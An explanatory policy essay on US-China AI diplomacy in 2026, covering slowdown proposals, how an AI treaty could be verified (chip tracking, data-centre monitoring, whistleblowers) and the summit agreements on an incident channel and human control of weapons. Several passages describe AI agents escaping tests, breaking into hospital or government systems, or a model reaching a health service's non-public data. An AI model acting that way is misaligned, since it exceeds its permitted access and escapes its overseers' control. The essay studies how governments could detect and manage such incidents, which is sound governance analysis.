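China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fear-mongering, and state newspapers attacked Amodei's motives. *Global Times* accused him of using safety to hold back China and shut it out of global rule-making, according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. *China Daily* compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper as supporting cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone". State newspapers can't commit the government, but *China Daily* objected to the terms of Amodei's plan, not to the idea that the two countries should manage risks together.

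Some Western critics raised the same problem. Falcucci, in a letter to *The Straits Times* titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". Falcucci would have emphasised what both countries stand to lose. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Competitors might reasonably wonder whether a leader who proposes slowing down is trying to protect his position.

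A slowdown is a capability limit while it lasts, but nobody will join one without evaluators, warnings and common tests, so limits and coordination depend on each other. Amodei's proposals combine a mutual limit with an imposed one, and the two conflict. He wants China to slow down alongside the United States and also to stay as far behind as possible, but a wider gap makes the trailing country more reluctant to pause, as in the moratorium model. So the terms that make a slowdown acceptable to Washington are the ones most likely to make Beijing refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal, which might work but would also confirm Beijing's suspicions.

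The United States might not need China's agreement to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. They copy models, reuse proven methods and pick up published ideas. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would get that material about six months later too, and the real gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies may use would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates, and Chinese companies might need American models less than estimated.

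If ChinaTalk is right, Washington could slow its companies down first and see how Beijing responded. A slowdown that left the American lead almost intact would be easier to get through Congress, because the United States would give up very little. But for the same reason, even a country bent on dominance could accept it, so Beijing would learn very little from it about what Washington wants.

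## Can either kind of agreement be checked?

If Washington and Beijing made a promise about AI, each would want a way to check that the other was keeping it, which is called verification. Rivals could check almost anything by letting each other's inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they rarely allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*: an inspector who sees enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise may also see enough to help a rival defeat that country.

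### When proof gives away too much

Suppose two countries both want to ban a new weapon. As in the earlier games, each gets 4 points if the ban holds and 2 if they race. One of them has ten military bases and could build the weapon secretly at any of them. If it cheats undetected, it gets 7 points, but if inspectors catch it, the race resumes and it gets 2. Inspectors who visit n bases have an n in 10 chance of finding the weapon, so cheating is worth 7 − 0.5n points on average. If inspectors can visit six bases, cheating averages 4 points, which is no more than the country gets by keeping the ban, so the other country insists on six.

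But the inspectors will also notice where the air defences are. Suppose that breaking the deal and using what it has learned is worth 2 points to the inspecting country, plus half a point for each base visited, or 2 + 0.5n for n bases. With more than four bases, that exceeds the 4 points from keeping the ban, so the inspected country can safely open only four. The ban fails, and each country gets 2 points instead of 4.

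If each visit gave away only a quarter of a point, the inspected country could open as many as eight bases, and the ban would work. The ban would also work if satellites alone had a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, because nobody would need to visit.

Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their more general model, two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. Inspectors could then see everything and report any cheating at once, which would leave the cheating state no better off than without a deal.

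However, Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspections can't make a country want restraint. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to let a rival watch its progress.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows how much damage the trade-off can do. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated the programmes would learn how he protected himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide. Washington could make the same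 mistake if Beijing refused to let inspectors into a data centre.

A country may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because France would have learned how few supplies Britain had, and therefore how little it could rely on Britain's promise of protection. A country short of AI chips might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

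The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in 1987, when they banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory, and the final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), two Soviet missiles, only one of them banned, looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. The Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

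### Models, chips and data centres

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but some are much easier to control than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask whether outsiders can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, a rival needs to inspect more closely. If the technology is used throughout both, each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

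They applied these questions to 24 technologies. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so states have accepted inspectors. Warships belong to a huge shipping industry, but they look different from cargo ships, so the naval powers could rely on spies to check compliance. Drones and cyber weapons are widespread and hard to tell from civilian technology, which puts them in the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. The ban on biological weapons is an exception, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it for years.

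A technology can move in or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, which were easy to distinguish from space launch sites, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites, though both changes would have helped. Satellites themselves moved into the dead zone as they became more versatile. When the two governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle.

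Vaynman and Volpe's case for putting AI in the dead zone too is strongest for models. The same model can summarise documents for a hospital or an air force, and an inspector would need to see its inner workings and how people used it to find out which. AI chips are easier to recognise because few other products resemble them, and a large data centre is easy to see from the air, but an inspector can't tell whom either serves just by seeing it.

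A limit that applied to everyone would avoid part of this difficulty. If an agreement capped all large training runs, inspectors would need to know only how big a run was, not whether it was military. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the period between the wars. If the great powers had banned all motor vehicles, inspectors would not have had to tell civilian lorries from army ones, but civilians would have lost the use of lorries. A cap on all AI training is likewise easier to check than a ban on military AI, but it restricts hospitals and businesses more.

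### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that new chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

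Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it found the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public information, so intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner.

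A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Governments don't yet use the method for export controls, though they could build it with existing technology. It can't show what the chip is computing, and a chip that stops answering may have been smuggled or may just be broken. Scher and colleagues would use tracking through a chip's built-in software only to supplement other evidence.

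Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may escape notice among ordinary buildings. Electricity records can help, but not if the owner has private generators.

Those smaller sites matter a great deal under a strict treaty. A 5-megawatt data centre with 5,000 H100s, running at half speed, could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about five days. A cluster of just over 16 H100s, the most the draft allows to go undeclared, would use about as much power as a few electric ovens, so satellites would not find it.

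A government might also hide chips deliberately, perhaps underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model, and that nobody had seriously studied how easily others could detect one.

### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out whether it is breaking the rules. They could live on site, watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras and measure the power and data going in and out. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough, because inspectors who lost confidence in their instruments could have the whole building switched off. Inspection needs little new technology and could start soon after governments agreed to it. But it can't detect chips kept elsewhere, and it reveals more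 about the inspected country than the other methods do. Daley lists what a foreign inspector might learn: how quickly a country can bring computing power together, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how its best laboratory organises training.

Records produced by hardware could reveal less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to produce them, all for projects that use thousands of chips for months. In one, the chips themselves keep a protected log of what they run. This offers the fullest view, but China and the United States would each have to trust logs from the other's chips. Many existing chips might not be secure enough and would need replacing.

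Another way is to put a recording device on every cable that enters or leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one that stores a "hash", a short code calculated from the data. The inspector keeps only the codes, which don't reveal the data. Later the inspector can pick some codes at random and demand the original data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to anyone. If the owner has changed even one character, the code won't match. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, but the device can't catch data that leaves on an unrecorded cable or is carried out by hand. A treaty can't rely on the design yet, because it still needs a demonstration device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

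Inspectors could also measure the electric current a chip draws, which follows different patterns when it is training a model and when it is answering customers' questions. A company that declared one and did the other might therefore be caught. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this on an Nvidia H200, including with training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. This is a good start, but the test covered one type of chip in a cooperative laboratory, and a government trying to cheat would have thousands of chips and plenty of time to practise disguising the pattern.

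Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade all these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They are more optimistic about the long run, because a cheat would have to defeat several independent methods at once. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that many of the devices don't exist yet.

### Employees who talk

A secret AI project needs researchers, technicians and maintenance staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year, with offers of asylum and ways to send messages that a police state could not intercept. Whistleblowers can also report things that foreign inspectors never see, such as a model that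 a company uses only internally.

The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. With only 20 people, it is 18 percent. With 500 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance, perhaps because they fear for their families, it is 39 percent. A government that meant to cheat would therefore keep the team small, which would be easier if AI could do more of the research.

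Interviews with staff can expose inconsistent stories, but they may fail if people lie well. Defectors can also come forward too late. The United States learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected during a family quarrel, years after inspections began.

### How sure is sure enough?

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but as Daley points out, no scientist had calculated that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

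Daley thinks better technology could even make agreement harder. AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in a mass of data will also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule from the same data, perhaps years later. The inspected country then offers less data, the other country becomes less certain, and opponents of the treaty demand more access. He wants the two countries to test monitoring devices together before they negotiate, to measure what the devices detect and what they leak. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban.

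### Checking promises about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't check what a rival has, they should try to agree on how it behaves. They acknowledge the serious drawback that a state may discover a violation only after the damage is done.

Some agreements on conduct need the same checks as a cap. Daley's main example is a promise to announce every large training run in advance, which would leave both countries free to build whatever they liked. To check that China was keeping the promise, the United States would still need the chip records, satellites and informants that a cap requires, because it would have to be able to find unannounced runs. But a mistake would do less harm than under a cap. A country that trusted a false announcement would be caught off guard, but it would not have held back its own research.

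A promise to report accidents is partly checkable. If AI agents break into a foreign bank, the bank's records will expose a government that kept quiet. But if a model escapes its controls inside a laboratory and the staff stop it in time, outsiders may never find out unless an employee talks. Governments could therefore hide near misses most easily, and reports of those may be the most useful for preventing the next accident.

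Outsiders can hardly check a promise to keep people in control of a weapon. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch between the two modes with a software update. An inspection would therefore show only how the drone worked at the time. To verify the promise, a rival would need continuous access to the software that controls the weapon, which an armed force is very unlikely to share. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive.

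Other agreements need little checking because no one gains by breaking them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once they have agreed on a shop, neither has a reason to go to the other one. Two governments that have agreed which line to use in an emergency, and which computer logs to send, are in much the same position. Each can test the line at any time, and a government that stopped answering would lose its own way to explain an accident.

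### Comparing the commitments

A violation matters more if the violator can keep what it gained. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can have it destroyed, but a government that has finished training an illegal model can copy it to another building before they arrive. Daley writes that finding out after that "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors therefore have to catch violations of a cap during training, while an agreement to report accidents may still be useful if an accident is discovered a month late.

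| Commitment | What others must see | Who could see it | What a violator could gain before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on very large training runs | Where large groups of chips are and what they run | Inspectors, satellites, spies, employees | A finished model, if discovery takes weeks |
| Cap on small training runs | A few racks of chips in an ordinary building | Mostly employees and spies | Perhaps years of progress |
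| Limits on a rival's chips | Who owns and rents each chip | Manufacturers, data centres, customs officers | Months of extra computing |
| Notice of large training runs | The same as for a cap on them | The same people | A surprise lead |
| Reports of accidents | The accident, and when the government knew | Victims and employees | Time to hide or repair the damage |
| No attacks on nuclear control systems | The break-in and who was behind it | The victim, if it notices | Possibly a decisive advantage in a crisis |
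| Human control of weapons | The weapon's software at the moment of use | Almost nobody outside | Faster weapons, possibly until a war |
| A hotline | Whether anyone answers | Both governments | Very little |

The first two rows may not stay separate for long. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs a 10-megawatt data centre today will need one of about 1 megawatt in two years, and satellites might miss a data centre that small.

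## What have the United States and China agreed, and has it changed their conduct?

By late November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious accidents, and that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had agreed to limit what its AI could do, and China hadn't confirmed everything American officials announced after the latest summit.

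| Date and place | What came of it | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | One round of talks, with no agreement | Both |
| November 2024, Lima | People will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| May 2026, Beijing | A plan for a formal dialogue on AI | China in May, both by September |
| September 2026, Washington | The dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Both |
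| November 2026, Shenzhen | People will be involved in major military actions | United States only |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI, with no content yet | Trump only |

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and didn't hold a second round of talks while Biden was president.

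That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States did not have to change its policy, because it had adopted the same one for its own arsenal in 2022. China did change its position slightly, since American officials had been asking it to make such a commitment. But the two leaders set up no way to check that either country was keeping the commitment.

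Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing ended without a joint statement, according to AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026). Four days after Trump left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Some specialists thought the dialogue mattered more than the trade deals. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the new institutions a profound achievement that had attracted little notice. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also described a more pragmatic approach to AI.

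The two governments discussed AI again in September, alongside trade talks held just before Xi came to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. This was the two countries' first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, although her magazine, *Fortune*, called it simply their first.

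At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is the name of the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government continued to call it AI.

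The governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. This could matter for AI because a navy that lost control of an autonomous vessel would want to reach the other country's officers quickly, whether or not diplomats considered it an AI incident.

### How would the incident channel work?

The United States and China have publicly settled only that a channel will exist for warning each other about AI incidents, not how it will work. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Someone at the company has to notice and tell the US government. An official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and someone has to send the warning to a Chinese official who can understand it. The Chinese government then has to decide whether to believe the warning and what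 to do about it.

Officials and analysts have suggested several kinds of incident that could trigger a warning between the two governments. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Paul Triolo expects a warning if an agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

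The choice of trigger would greatly affect how often the governments had to warn each other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but a rule that covered only serious harm might not have. A low threshold would give each government more practice at sending warnings and more information about near misses, but it would also make companies reveal more of their mistakes to a rival.

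The channel's staffing is also undecided. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. A useful warning might have to include details of how an agent escaped, which the recipient could also use to attack the company that built it.

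In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody knew which incidents would count or what a warning would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would report or what the recipient should do. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's accident for an attack. These gaps matter because the channel is supposed to prevent that mistake.

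It isn't clear whether the round of talks due by November took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention those subjects, and by 17 November neither government had announced a date.

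Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen two days later, and that conversation may have been the promised exchange. In September, The Korea Times had taken the White House's announcement to mean a conversation between the two leaders. But Sisson and other experts who spoke to VOA hoped for something more practical, such as sharing information about recent incidents and safety methods. Neither government has publicly described doing this, though officials could have done it in private.

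### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had reached an important agreement about military AI.

His description, which AsiaOne quotes, leaves the scope of the promise unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first wording would require a person to approve a drone's choice of target, while the second might let software choose targets once a general had approved the campaign. As Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, the US government hasn't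 explained how much human involvement would be enough.

The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't mention any limits on military systems, Centrum.cz notes. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had already called in Washington two months earlier for AI to stay under human control, so his words don't indirectly confirm Bessent's claim either.

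China has neither confirmed nor denied the American claim that the two leaders agreed on human control of military SI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xi may have agreed in conversation without wanting to publish a promise that would constrain his generals. But the leaders did put some military matters in writing that day, issuing a declaration with President Putin of Russia that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

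Even a confirmed promise would need more detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He supports keeping people in charge but warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions belong to people. He also thinks nobody has worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

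The "minimum guardrails" that some outlets reported are even less substantial. The phrase comes from Trump's NBC interview on the day of the summit. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, reports that he said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presented this as an agreement in its headline, but Trump was describing an opinion he and Xi shared.

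He went slightly further in Washington the next day, telling reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." This was a plan to reach an agreement later. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. That cooperation could include guardrails, but the promise doesn't commit Beijing to any.

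Wider declarations on military AI contain shared principles but no binding limits. The United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but neither endorsed the declaration that 35 countries signed at the follow-up conference in Spain in February 2026. China has also joined the Netherlands in a statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

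### What were they doing at the same time?

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Under the two countries' 2025 trade truce, Washington was supposed to hold off on new technology restrictions and China was supposed to keep supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complained that rare earths weren't arriving in the expected quantities. Beijing threatened countermeasures in response to the chip rule.

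This truce is a better guide than the AI agreements to how the two governments treat a bargain that requires real sacrifices. Each gave up something valuable, and each now has grounds to say that the other isn't keeping its side. An AI agreement that required such sacrifices could lead to the same complaints, especially if compliance were harder to measure than a shipment of minerals.

Bessent promoted the incident channel, and NDTV reports that his department helped draft the latest restrictions. The two policies are compatible, but Chinese officials deciding how much to tell him about an accident have to consider how else he might use the information.

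Trump spoke against global regulation on the day he met Xi. He told the APEC leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position. Trump's speech doesn't strictly rule out guardrails, because he could accept a deal between two governments and still oppose rules made by many, but it makes guardrails that slow development unlikely.

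Meanwhile, China was promoting its own institutions. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). These proposals could give poorer countries a cheaper alternative to Western AI and bring China customers and influence over technical standards.

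None of this breaks a promise to the United States. It also requires little restraint from China, because an organisation that helps other countries use AI does not limit the systems that Chinese companies or armed forces build. Chinese leaders can therefore support international cooperation in Shanghai and compete as hard as before, much as Trump can agree to a hotline while refusing to slow down.

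### Has anything changed?

If the agreements had made either government more restrained, that government might have accepted a disadvantage, changed its publicly stated beliefs about the other, or changed what it spends or deploys.

These promises seem to require little of a government, although setting up a hotline properly would take some money, staff and openness. Even a government that wanted to dominate AI would be glad to have a hotline, attend talks and promise that people will stay in charge. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of restrained governments and 90 percent of ambitious ones would accept such terms. An observer who initially thought a rival was equally likely to be restrained or ambitious would, after seeing it accept, put the chance that it was restrained at only 51 percent.

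By November, Trump had domestic reasons to accept guardrails, although he had campaigned hard against them. His party had just lost the midterm elections, voters from both parties had objected to unlimited data centre construction, and technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, as KJZZ reported. Talking about guardrails with Xi may have helped him at home, so his change of position may be a weaker signal than it might seem. He would give a clearer signal by accepting a guardrail that American companies disliked.

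The leaders' stated beliefs about each other have hardly changed. In September, Trump said that whoever won AI would win. After returning from Shenzhen he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", the same belief under the new name. Bessent warned a week before the summit that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the summit was the friendliest Trump-Xi meeting of the year but wouldn't alter America's basic decision to compete. Xi praised Trump's efforts to improve relations, but warmth towards one American president doesn't amount to a new view of Washington.

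What Americans say about the technology itself shows slightly better signs of change. Trump dismissed AI taking over the world as a hoax in September, but in November he said, "Problem is, it may be too super." Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement in 2025 and now runs AI at Meta, published an essay three days after the Shenzhen meeting. He found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Greater fear of the technology could make a pause easier to agree on, as in the moratorium model, but a joking remark by Trump and an essay by an executive don't show that American policy is moving toward one.

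Neither government has announced cancelling, delaying or shrinking an AI programme because of the agreements. Trump told reporters after the summit that he wanted more data centres in the United States. He also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be comfortable selling none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own.

China has been ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips since before the September agreement, because of its push for self-reliance rather than out of restraint. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written after the May summit, reported that no H200s were known to have reached China since Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025.

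But a hotline isn't meant to reduce spending, and two months is a short time to judge one. Its real test will be a serious accident, and neither government has said it has used the channel. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about risk, including what each country can do within its own system. Analysts quoted by CBS News also valued the September working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

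Sceptics see the friendliness as a way for both leaders to pursue other interests. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. On this view, Beijing has reason to be agreeable about AI safety whether or not it worries about AI. Chris McGuire doubts that the relationship can support much more than talks, but he thinks talks can help the two governments understand the risks.

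Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. His description fits the record better than calling the diplomacy a thaw or a sham. The United States has pursued communication and containment at once, and China has accepted the communication while building its own chip supply and partnerships.

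Trump and Xi could add some detail when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The most useful next step would be to name the people who will run the incident channel and agree on what they must report. But trade may take up most of the time. AsiaOne expects the meeting to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires sooner, at the end of November.
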